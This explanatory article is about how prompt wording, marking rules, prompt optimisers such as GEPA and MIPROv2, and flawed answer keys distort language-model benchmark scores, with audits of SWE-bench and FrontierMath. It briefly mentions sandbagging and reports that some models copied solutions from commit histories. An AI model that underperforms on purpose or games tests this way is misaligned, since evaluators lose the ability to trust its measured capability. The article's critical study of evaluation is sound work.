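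That average overstates the practical effect. On OpenbookQA, a public benchmark, tau was −0.11, but the models already did very well and tuning barely helped, so tiny differences must have decided the order. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimisation only once and say they didn't measure how much results would vary between runs. The safer conclusion is that a company choosing between models with similar scores should tune a prompt for each before deciding, and that this seldom matters when one model is far ahead.

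### Why "ceiling" claimed too much

The November 2025 version of the Stanford paper, titled *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust Evaluation of Language Models*, made a stronger claim than the current one. Its abstract stated that evaluators risk underestimating a model unless they approximate its "ceiling", meaning its prompt ceiling, and its conclusion stated that the study had estimated these ceilings. The current abstract describes how "prompt choice" affects leaderboards, and the methods section gives the aim as measuring prompt sensitivity. The tables now describe the highlighted scores as the highest among the methods evaluated, rather than as "ceiling" performance.

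The current wording is safer. Two prompts with clearly different scores are enough to show that scores depend on the prompt, but the best score from five methods is only the highest found, which may not be the highest possible.

GPT-4o's best score on MMLU-Pro under the paper's five methods was 71.1%, which would have been described as its ceiling in the November text. Aali and colleagues then tried a sixth method, an optimiser called GEPA, and GPT-4o scored 73.2%. The difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests that 71.1% may not be the ceiling. Scores also don't always level off after step-by-step reasoning. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning and 78.8% with one of the optimisers.

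A smaller problem with the headline gain of 6% is that Aali and colleagues picked the method with the highest test score for each model, then subtracted the standard prompt's score. The optimisers had never seen the test questions, but choosing between methods by test score favours those that got lucky. If five prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of the five on a benchmark of 308 questions would look about 3 points better than it was. The true bias is smaller because all five were tested on the same questions, so much of their error was shared.

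The average gain is about 6.1 points when each model gets its best method, and 5.7 if we fix step-by-step reasoning in advance for every model. So choosing the best method for each model can have added only a few tenths of a point to the average. It could matter more for the rankings on a single benchmark, where a point or two often decides the order.

The November text covered only four models and reported a gain of 4% and changed rankings on three of seven benchmarks. Adding two open models raised these figures to 6% and five of seven. With more models, more pairs can swap places, so the second count depends partly on which models the researchers included.

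### Wording, format and marking

Earlier studies also raised concerns about prompt wording, and *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises several of them. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that a prompt format's performance on one model does little to predict its performance on another. Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard by changing the format without changing the meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found in a large study that paraphrasing the instruction can change both scores and rankings.

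In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that much of this sensitivity came from the marking. Many benchmarks mark answers with rigid rules. If the right category for a letter is "home" and the model answers "This concerns damage to a house", a program that looks for an exact match will mark it wrong. Other benchmarks compare the probabilities that the model gives to each option instead of marking a written answer. A new prompt can therefore change the score by changing the form of the answer, even when it doesn't change whether the answer is right.

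Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve versions of the prompt for each. They marked the answers once by the usual rules, where such rules existed, and once with another language model that judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% by the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible for twelve scores with that standard deviation, so it may be a slip for 1.7.) On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave results as stable as the judge's. The large variation therefore came from crude marking rules, and a careful program could avoid it.

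Rankings also became steadier under the judge. Hua and colleagues measured how well the rankings under different prompts agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement. For the four open models, agreement rose from 0.15 by the usual rules to 0.50 under the judge on GPQA, and from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. The headline GPQA figure under the judge is 0.90, but it includes three commercial models that the usual rules didn't cover, so comparing it with 0.15 overstates the improvement.

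The wording of a judge's prompt can matter too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models while rewording the judge's instructions in five ways. On SQuAD v2, which tests whether answers about a passage are correct, GPT-4o ranged from first place to third, and tau between the rankings was only 0.18. When the judge rated conversations, the order never changed. Each task had only 100 samples, so a few different verdicts could reorder models that were close together.

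Some tasks also need answers in a fixed format, because other software has to read them. Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026), in *Format Matters*, varied only the output format in two such tasks: identifying what a speaker wants and finding names in text. F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and wrong items, changed by 2 to 46 points depending on the model and the data. If an insurance company feeds the model's answers straight into its filing system, an answer in the wrong format is a failure that a lenient judge would hide.

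Human markers in the study by Hua and colleagues agreed that rewording the prompt rarely changed how many answers were right. For 73% of questions, the answers to all twelve prompts were either all right or all wrong. On GPQA the figure was only 52%, so rewording changed the result at least once for nearly half of those questions.

### A hundred answers to each question

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, also used GPQA. The team put 198 of the benchmark's hardest questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 100 times for each of four prompts. The baseline asked for the answer in a set format, and a second prompt dropped the format. The other two kept the format but opened with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The answers varied from run to run even though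 the researchers had set the models to choose the most probable text each time.

GPT-4o got one question right 61 percentage points more often with "Please" than with "I order", and a different question right 63 points more often with "I order". Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction out of 198 questions, without correcting for having looked at so many. The smallest differences on the list (around 22 points) could therefore be chance, but the largest are far too big for that. But over the whole set, GPT-4o's results for the two prompts differed by at most 4 points on any pass mark, and none of those differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o mini did 6.6 points better with "Please" on one pass mark.

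A model asked the same question 100 times will often answer correctly only some of the time, so scoring it requires a pass mark. A question it gets right 60 times fails if the pass mark is 100 or 90, but passes if it is 51. The question also passes under a rule common in computer science, which requires only one right answer in 100 attempts. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o passed about 30% of the questions at a pass mark of 100, 36% at 90 and 47% at 51. Changing the pass mark therefore moved its score by about 17 points, far more than politeness did.

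Meincke and colleagues conclude that at the strictest standard neither model did significantly better than random guessing, which they set at 25% because each question has four options. But someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get a question right 100 times out of 100, and would get at least 51 right less than once in ten million tries, so a pass rate of 30% is far better than that kind of guessing. The 25% baseline fits a guesser who picks one option and repeats it. That is closer to how a model behaves on the settings the team chose, but these models weren't fully consistent either. Without the format instruction, GPT-4o mini passed only about 17% of questions at the strictest standard, well below the 25% baseline.

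Whether the format instruction seems to matter also depends on the pass mark. At the strictest standard, removing it lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1, and Meincke and colleagues call formatting consistently important. At the 51 mark, removing it lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points and raised GPT-4o mini's by the same amount, and neither change was significant. So the instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without changing which answer the models usually gave. Some of the drop may have come from marking, if free-form answers were occasionally hard to read.

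None of these standards suits every use. The insurance company sorts each letter once, so it needs the average share of right answers, which a single run over many letters estimates well. If the company let the model answer three times and took a majority vote, the 51 mark would be a better guide. If a mistake could leave a customer without cover, the staff might want the 100 mark.

A small change in an average score can hide many changed answers, even when researchers don't repeat the questions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) compared individual answers before and after prompt optimisation. On LegalBench-Hearsay, where the model decides whether evidence counts as hearsay, the number of correct answers changed by only one, but between 13 and 17 answers (27 to 35% of the test set) switched from right to wrong or wrong to right.

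Choosing the better of "Please" and "I order" for each question would score higher than using either one throughout, just as tailored prompts can outperform a single standing prompt. But *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), which tested offers of payment and threats, found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help on which question. A user who doesn't already know a question's answer therefore can't tell which wording to choose.

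## How is the best prompt searched for, and when has the search run out?

Nobody can tell in advance which wording will suit which question, but a company can still look for the prompt that does best on average. The insurance company's staff did this by hand with 200 prompts. Prompt optimisers automate the search, and they differ mainly in where their candidate prompts come from and how they divide a limited number of test runs among those candidates. MIPROv2 and GEPA, two optimisers available in DSPy, differ greatly in both.

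### MIPROv2 prepares the parts and then searches the combinations

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original MIPRO. The DSPy documentation describes how the current version works.

MIPROv2 begins by collecting worked examples. It has the model sort letters from the training data using the starting prompt. When the answer is right, it saves the letter with the model's response, including any reasoning. It then groups these examples into sets, which by default contain up to four of them plus up to four letters labelled only with their correct categories.

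Next, a language model writes candidate instructions. MIPROv2 gives it a summary of the training data, a summary of the program that wraps the task, some of the collected examples, and a randomly chosen tip, such as to be creative or concise.

The last step looks for the best pairing of an instruction with a set of examples. At its most thorough setting, MIPROv2 prepares 18 of each, which makes 324 pairings for a task with one prompt. A task that passes through two prompts in sequence has 104,976 combinations, because each prompt gets its own pairing. MIPROv2 can't test them all, so it uses Bayesian optimisation, which keeps a statistical estimate of how good each choice is and uses it to pick a promising pairing for the next trial. Each trial uses only 35 questions by default. Every five trials, MIPROv2 takes the pairing with the best average so far and scores it on the whole development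 set. At the end, it returns the pairing with the best score on that whole set.

A score on 35 questions is imprecise. A prompt with a true accuracy of 70% could score 55% or 85% by chance. The running estimate partly compensates, because the same instruction appears in several trials with different examples.

The larger weakness is that the list of parts never changes once the trials start. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues point out that the optimiser can't use what it learns from the scores to write better instructions. If all 18 instructions leave out the rule that a neighbour's burst pipe is a liability claim, none of the 324 pairings will include it.

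Their tests on an open model, Llama 3 8B, show that instructions and examples help in different ways. One task required a different answer format for people, dates and places. Accuracy was 6.0% with the starting prompt, 10.4% with the best examples, 14.6% with the best instruction and 23.3% with both. On a set of heart disease records, tuning the instruction didn't help (25.8%, against 26.8% at the start), while examples raised accuracy to 79.2%. The starting instruction for that task didn't say which signs pointed to disease, and the optimisers were poor at working out such criteria.

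### GEPA reads the failures and rewrites the prompt

GEPA keeps writing new prompts throughout the search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a pool that contains only the starting prompt and repeat the following steps:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three training questions. It records the model's reasoning, its answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as a list of documents the model failed to find.
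2. A language model reads this record and rewrites the prompt to fix what went wrong.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three questions and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
4. If the score has improved, GEPA scores the new prompt on the whole development set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget of test runs is used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the development set.

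In the first step, GEPA can pick a prompt that isn't the best overall. Suppose prompt A sorts nearly all home claims correctly but fails on pet insurance, while prompt B does the opposite and is slightly worse overall. A greedy optimiser would work only on A and discard B. GEPA records which prompts scored highest on each development question, drops any prompt that another matches or beats on every question, and picks at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on more questions. B therefore stays in the pool, and a later rewrite may build on its handling of pet insurance.

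Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The average score was 48.8% with the starting prompts, 54.9% with greedy selection, 54.0% when the optimiser kept the top four prompts, and 61.3% with GEPA's rule. In one greedy search that they chart, the first rewrite helped, but the optimiser used the rest of its budget without improving on it. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, greedy selection lowered the score from 36.9% to 30.4%.

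They also compared GEPA with MIPROv2, giving each nearly the same number of test runs (within about 10%). On six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score rose from 53.0% to 58.7% with MIPROv2 and to 65.2% with GEPA. These are the developers' own tests, and one of the six benchmarks had only 30 problems, each attempted five times.

Three questions are very few for deciding whether a rewrite helped. Suppose a prompt has a true accuracy of 60%, and its answers and those of the rewrite vary independently. A rewrite that is no better will still beat the original about 34% of the time, and one that is five percentage points better will beat it about 39% of the time. A rewrite with an accuracy of 20% will beat it only about 6% of the time. The check can therefore screen out bad rewrites using few questions, but the development set is needed to choose among the rest.

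Every optimiser faces a trade-off between trying many prompts on a few questions and trying a few prompts on many. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) argues that this trade-off is more severe in prompt search than in ordinary machine learning, because noise from small sets of questions distorts the signal that guides the search.

### Six optimisers on 1,118 chess puzzles

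Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared six prompt optimisers on eight models in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They chose chess because a program can mark the answers for almost nothing, and because new puzzles are easy to get when models have seen the old ones. The study cost about $800.

The study took 1,118 chess puzzles from the website Lichess and used half for optimisation and half for testing. The model receives a position as text, along with a list of the legal moves, and has to name the best one. Solutions run from one to five moves, and the model must get every move right. The optimisers GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA could change both instructions and examples. COPRO changed only instructions, while BootstrapFewShot and BootstrapRandomSearch only added examples. Each optimiser ran three times on each of eight models, except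 that SIMBA doesn't work with one of them, which makes 141 runs. A ninth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the new instructions.

The table gives the share of the 559 test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs, with the starting prompt and with the best optimiser for each model.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.7% (SIMBA) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% (GEPA) |
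| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% (SIMBA) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% (GEPA) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% (GEPA) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% (GEPA) |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% (GEPA) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% (SIMBA) |

Lesort and colleagues report significant gains for four of the eight models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained 7.6 points, or about 42 puzzles, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 27B and Jev 1.13 each gained 10 or 11 puzzles. The researchers ran about 43 tests without correcting for the number, but chance alone would produce roughly two significant results, and they found 14. Most of the gains are therefore probably real, though DeepSeek's is less certain because only one of the six optimisers tried on it produced a significant gain.

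Flash Lite moved from third place to first, and the order of the other seven didn't change. Its lead over Muse Spark was only 1.1 points, about as much as either model's score varied between runs.

Optimising a prompt could also lower a model's score. BootstrapFewShot took GPT-5.6 Luna from 31.7% to 23.2%, and both it and MIPROv2 made results worse more often than not. In 21 of the 141 runs, the optimiser found no prompt that it rated higher than the starting one, which it returned unchanged.

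The researchers then took the best prompt from each model except Luna, whose selected prompt hadn't changed, and gave it to the other seven models. Of the 49 combinations, 31 improved the recipient's score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. Flash Lite had gained the most, but its prompt lowered the scores of five of the other seven models. The prompt from Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, raised the scores of all seven others by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Agrawal and colleagues had also found that prompts GEPA tuned on Qwen3 8B transferred well, raising GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 5.6 points when MIPROv2 worked on GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

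Three of the models that improved at chess puzzles also played short games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, but the average quality of their moves didn't improve significantly.

Lesort and colleagues acknowledge two choices that limit what their results show. They ran every optimiser on its recommended settings rather than giving them equal budgets. GEPA could use about 3,400 test runs per search, while BootstrapFewShot collected one set of examples in a single round, so some of GEPA's advantage may come from searching longer. They also started from a deliberately minimal prompt of 55 characters, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The study therefore measures how much an optimiser improves on that sentence, and a chess coach might have improved it as much in an afternoon.

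The set-up also limited which prompts the optimisers could reach. Each request included a fixed instruction to give a move "without reasoning or labels", and several models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered in about a dozen tokens. The search therefore largely excluded prompts that make a model work through the position in writing, although step-by-step reasoning gave most of the gain in the Stanford study of HELM scores. The set P, as defined earlier, was smaller in this study than it is for a chatbot user.

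### Why the winning score is too high

Every optimiser picks the prompt with the highest score, and some of that score is luck. Suppose the insurance company tries 50 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on its own 100 questions. The scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 80%, although it is no better than the other 49.

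Optimisers usually score all their candidates on the same questions, which shrinks the effect. If the 100 questions happen to be easy, all 50 scores go up together and no prompt gains on the others. Only the questions on which the prompts disagree can separate them. If any two prompts disagree in correctness on a share d of n questions, the winner's lead from luck is about

2.25 × √(d / 2n).

Prompts with unrelated errors would disagree on 42% of the questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), which gives the 10-point lead above. Rewordings of one prompt disagree much less. Hua and colleagues found that twelve prompts were all right or all wrong on 73% of questions, so two of them disagreed on at most about 15% on average. If the company's prompts disagree on 10%, the winner's lead falls to about 5 points. The winner's score can still be off by more than that, because the whole batch of questions may be unusually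 easy or hard.

Measurements suggest that the effect is often smaller than simple formulas predict. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) studied AutoML, software that automatically chooses and configures conventional machine-learning models. On 58 datasets, choosing by test score inflated accuracy by 0.11 points with two candidates and by 0.27 with 80. The theoretical limit for 80 candidates was 1.30 points, about five times as much.

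Prompt optimisers often work with much less data, and the inflation can then account for an entire gain. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a page of advice that goes before each task, on mathematics problems with the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash. To estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce, they took the difference between the old and new scores on each problem, shifted these differences so that they averaged zero, and flipped their signs at random to simulate a candidate. They simulated as many candidates as the optimiser had tried, kept the best, and repeated this 20,000 times.

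SkillOpt tested 20 candidates on 50 problems and appeared to gain 6.0 points. In the simulation, luck alone typically produced a gain of 6.2 points, and on new problems SkillOpt's real gain was 0.4. GEPA tested three candidates on 100 problems and also gained 6.0 points, on a combined score that includes formatting and reliability. Luck would typically have produced a gain of 1.9 points, and rarely more than 4.9. On new problems GEPA kept 4.4 points of its gain. The number of candidates and problems would therefore have been a fair guide to which of the two gains was mostly real. Giummarra and colleagues treat the method as a diagnostic because real candidates resemble one another more than their simulated ones do.

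An edit that raises the score on the selection questions sometimes lowers it on the test questions. With Qwen3.8 27B on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several documents, SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits. That edit raised the selection score from 0.620 to 0.776, but the test score fell by 3.2 points.

Luck can mislead a search even if it considers only one candidate at a time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through the case of an edit that makes things worse by an amount equal to the standard error of the measurement. The edit will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. If both are 2 points, the measured gain in those cases averages about 1 point, while the true effect is a loss of 2. An optimiser that accepts whatever looks better will collect edits like this one.

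A fresh test set removes the bias. The winning prompt's luck on the development questions doesn't carry over to new ones, so a prompt with a true accuracy of 70% will on average score 70% there, whatever it scored before. With 100 new questions, the score can still be off by about nine points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This works only if the company chooses its prompt before looking at the test scores. If the staff see a score of 66%, rewrite the prompt and test it again on the same letters, those letters have become part of the development set.

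*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that prompt engineering needs separate data to get an unbiased estimate, not to stop the model from learning the training data, because its weights don't change. That is true of a short handwritten prompt but less so of an optimised one. GEPA instructs the model that rewrites its prompts to include niche facts about the task, and one resulting prompt mentions the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. MIPROv2 puts whole training questions and their answers into the prompt. New test questions therefore also check whether this material helps with questions outside the training set.

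### When to stop

Most optimisers stop when they run out of budget, so a better prompt may still exist. GEPA stops when it has used its allotted test runs, and MIPROv2 stops after a set number of trials.

*MAPRO* (2025), which tunes the prompts of several cooperating models together, has an explicit stopping rule. The search ends when none of the last few rounds (three, for example) has raised the score by more than a small tolerance, which the paper takes as a sign that the prompts have converged on the optimum. Three rounds are too few to show convergence. If every round had a 20% chance of finding an improvement, three in a row would still fail about half the time. It would take about 29 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the chance of improvement is below 10% per round, and even that would apply only to the kind of candidates the optimiser produces.

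A chart of the best score against the number of prompts tried is a better guide to whether the search has run out, but only if the scores come from questions that weren't used to choose the prompts. The best score on the development set can't go down as more prompts are tried, and luck tends to raise it. The table shows what the company would see on average if every prompt had a true accuracy of 70% and was tested on its own 100 questions.

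| Prompts tried | Best development score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 200 | 83% |

This looks like a successful search that is beginning to level off, though no prompt was better than the first. To avoid this, the company could set aside a third batch of letters that isn't used to choose prompts. After 10, 20, 40 and 80 prompts, and so on, the staff would take the prompt that leads on the development set and score it on this batch. If the prompts were all equally good, the scores on this batch would stay at around 70%. Doublings are sensible steps because, when the prompts are independent and come from one source, each doubling has an even chance of producing a new best.

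The searches in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* kept two prompts at a time and went only two rewrites deep. Scores on the development set improved steadily, but scores on the test set often flattened out. The paper predicts that a deeper and wider search would find much better prompts. That may be right, but it reports no such search, and the test scores could equally have flattened because the development gains were mostly luck.

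### The smallest gain worth finding

No test can show that a gain is exactly zero, so anyone who claims that a search has finished has to state how small a gain they are prepared to miss. The size of the test set then follows. If two prompts are about equally accurate and disagree in correctness on a share d of the questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(d / n).

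For d = 10%, ruling out a one-point gain takes about 3,800 questions. The 198 GPQA questions that Meincke and colleagues used would leave a margin of about 4.4 points either way if the model answered each question once per prompt. The company's 500 test letters would leave a margin of about 2.8 points.

Even with 3,800 questions, the company can rule out a one-point gain only if the two prompts happen to get nearly the same score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain, it would need about 7,800. It would also need more questions if the two prompts disagreed more often. On the hearsay questions in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, between 27% and 35% of answers changed, and at that rate ruling out a one-point gain would take 10,000 to 13,000 questions. If the two prompts were tested on different questions, it would take about 16,000 for each prompt at 70% accuracy.

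The same formula gives a second check on the chess results. Lesort and colleagues compared the gains with the variation between runs, but every run used the same 559 puzzles, so this test did not cover the uncertainty from the choice of puzzles. If the old and new prompts disagreed on 5% of the puzzles, the margin of error from that choice would be about 1.9 points. The gains of about two points for DeepSeek, Qwen and Jev are therefore borderline, while Flash Lite's gain of 7.6 points is well above the margin.

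Ruling out a large gain takes far fewer test questions than ruling out a small one, because the number needed falls with the square of the gain. If the insurance company decides that fewer than three extra letters in a hundred aren't worth another week of work, about 430 test letters are enough at 10% disagreement. The company has 500, so it can tell whether a particular new prompt is at least three points better than the old one, but it can't use this test to rule out gains from prompts that nobody has written yet.

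### When a plateau belongs to the optimiser

A prompt is a local maximum if no change the optimiser would try improves its score, even though a very different prompt would score higher. Scores level off there just as they would at the prompt ceiling. No efficient method can certify the best prompt in general unless P = NP, so the practical way to tell the two apart is to search again from a different starting prompt or with a different method.

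Repeating a run with the same optimiser shows how much its results vary. On Flash Lite, COPRO's three runs averaged 29.1% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so a single run could have shown a large gain or almost none. Starting from different prompts is a stronger test. The company could begin once with its plain prompt, once with a careful one written by its most experienced clerk, and once with a prompt that works well on another model. In a pilot for their study, Giummarra and colleagues started from a hand-tuned prompt, and neither GEPA nor SkillOpt improved it. They then switched to a minimal prompt to leave the optimisers room for improvement. An optimiser that makes large gains from one bare sentence may therefore be making up for a weak starting prompt. If it ends up where the clerk's prompt started, that is some evidence that both are near a limit.

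Giummarra and colleagues list signs that a prompt has little room left to improve: the starting score is strong, hand-tuned prompts don't help, and gains on the development set vanish on the test set. On HotpotQA, neither optimiser improved the test score of either model, and on Qwen3.8 27B GEPA returned the starting prompt. This is better evidence that little room is left than one optimiser failing on one model, but both optimisers have a language model read failures and suggest edits, so they may miss the same improvements.

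Trying optimisers that work differently is a stronger check. On Flash Lite, GEPA raised the score only from 26.3% to 27.0%, while SIMBA reached 33.9% with the same model, so a search with GEPA alone could have suggested that prompting had little to offer. On the heart disease records, searching over instructions alone would have shown a plateau at about 26%, more than 50 points below the score reached with examples.

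Even six optimisers can miss a better prompt. Their best result on DeepSeek V4 Pro was 16.3%, from GEPA, and none of the other five scored more than about half a point above the starting prompt. Jev's prompt, which the researchers had chosen for its score on Jev and never tuned for DeepSeek, scored 17.6%. The difference is about seven puzzles and could be chance, but finding the prompt took no further search, and none of the eighteen searches on DeepSeek had reached that score on average.

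## When scores stop rising, is the limit in the prompt, the model or the benchmark?

Suppose the insurance company's staff start three optimisers from different prompts, and the best score on new letters stays at 68%. This is a plateau, meaning that further search no longer measurably raises the best score found. The missing 32 points may have little to do with prompting, because some test letters may be labelled with the wrong category and others may be too vague for anyone to sort.

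The table lists five possible causes and an observation that would reveal each.

| Possible cause | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Saturated test | Good prompts and strong models all score close to the highest possible score, and a harder test of the same skill separates them again |
| Wrong answer keys | Experts who re-mark the questions disagree with the key |
| Missing information | Careful people who see only the same input can't find the answer either, and adding the missing fact raises the score |
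| Poor search | A different optimiser or starting prompt finds a better score on new questions |
| Model lacks the ability | Varied prompts keep failing on questions with correct keys and enough information, even when the prompt states the rule the question needs |

Several causes can apply at once. Lack of ability is the hardest to establish because the other four also produce flat scores, so the company should rule those out first. Sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability, would look the same as lack of ability.

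### What wrong answer keys do to the maximum

An answer key is the list of answers that a benchmark counts as correct. Suppose the clerks who labelled the 500 test letters got 25 of them wrong, or 5%. If a model sorts every letter correctly, its answers will differ from the key on those 25 and it will score 95%. If 5% is the usual error rate in the company's files, another batch of 500 would typically contain 20 to 30 wrong labels, so a perfect sorter would score 94% to 96%.

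The wrong labels also make the room for improvement look larger than it is. A prompt that scores 93% has about two points left to gain, not seven.

A score above 95% would be a warning sign. If the clerks always file damaged boat trailers under "motor" when the rules say "marine", an optimiser that uses the labelled letters can reproduce that error. The score then rises while the sorting gets worse, unless the company's goal is to match its clerks' decisions, including their mistakes.

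Wrong labels are easiest to find among the questions that every good prompt gets wrong. The company's best prompt fails on 160 letters, and nearly all 25 wrong labels will be among them, so about one in six of those letters has a wrong label, compared with one in twenty overall. But checking the failures finds only the labelling errors that lowered the model's score. Any that raised it are among the letters marked correct, so the staff should re-mark a random sample of those too.

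### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of models' programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. It passes if the change satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping the sound ones.

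The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It published the results in February 2026 as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

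The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

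If those 82 tasks rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would solve 418 of the 500, or about 84%, so the benchmark would be close to saturation in the low eighties. Anyone tuning a prompt on it would have seen scores flatten there and could easily have blamed the prompt or the model.

The 84% isn't a firm cap, because models sometimes have information about what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If the model that scored 80.9% passed a similar number this way, it solved only about 373 of the 418 sound tasks and had about 45 left to solve, so the benchmark may have been less saturated than it looked.

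OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited it too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

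The audit found that, as in the first benchmark, some tests were too strict and some descriptions left out requirements. Some descriptions also pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. In other tasks the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%.

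The best score implies that models can pass some tasks the engineers classed as broken. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 intact. Even if the model passed all 69 lenient tasks, it must also have passed at least 36 other broken ones. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. The higher figure would cap the score at 76%, below what models have achieved. Some of those tasks must therefore be solvable but harder than they should be, or the models had information they weren't supposed to have. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes) and had dropped the benchmark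 from its rankings.

### FrontierMath before and after correction

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with mostly secret answers. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. It corrected 123 problems in the main set and 12 in Tier 4, the hardest set, and removed 5 from the main set and 7 from Tier 4. That left 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

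If every error had caused the benchmark to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the organisation's newsletter, reports that models all score higher on the new version and rank in a similar order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first in June, with 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4.

How much a single model gained is less certain. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), which the marketing firm Digital Applied compiled from other sites' figures, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4 and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. A score of 35% on the original 50 problems is about 18 right answers. If the corrections made the model's answers to all 12 corrected problems right, and it had failed all 7 removed problems, it would have 30 out of 43, or 70%. The corrections can't fully explain the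 reported jump, so something else probably changed between the two runs, such as the settings or chance.

The same article reports that early human reviews had found errors in about 5% of problems, but the final figure was roughly eight times higher. An evaluator who relies on a first check to estimate how many answer keys are wrong could be far off, especially on questions that few people can answer.

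### When the answer isn't in the text

Correcting a benchmark's answer key doesn't help if the input lacks information the model needs. *The signal is the ceiling* found that a better prompt slightly improved predictions of baseball fans' ratings, and attributed much of the remaining error to missing information in the input. Andrew Hong, Jason Potteiger and Luis Zapata of Dimension Labs wrote the paper and ran the study on their company's own platform. They used comments and 0-to-10 ratings from 9,961 fans surveyed after the games of five Major League Baseball teams between March and June 2025.

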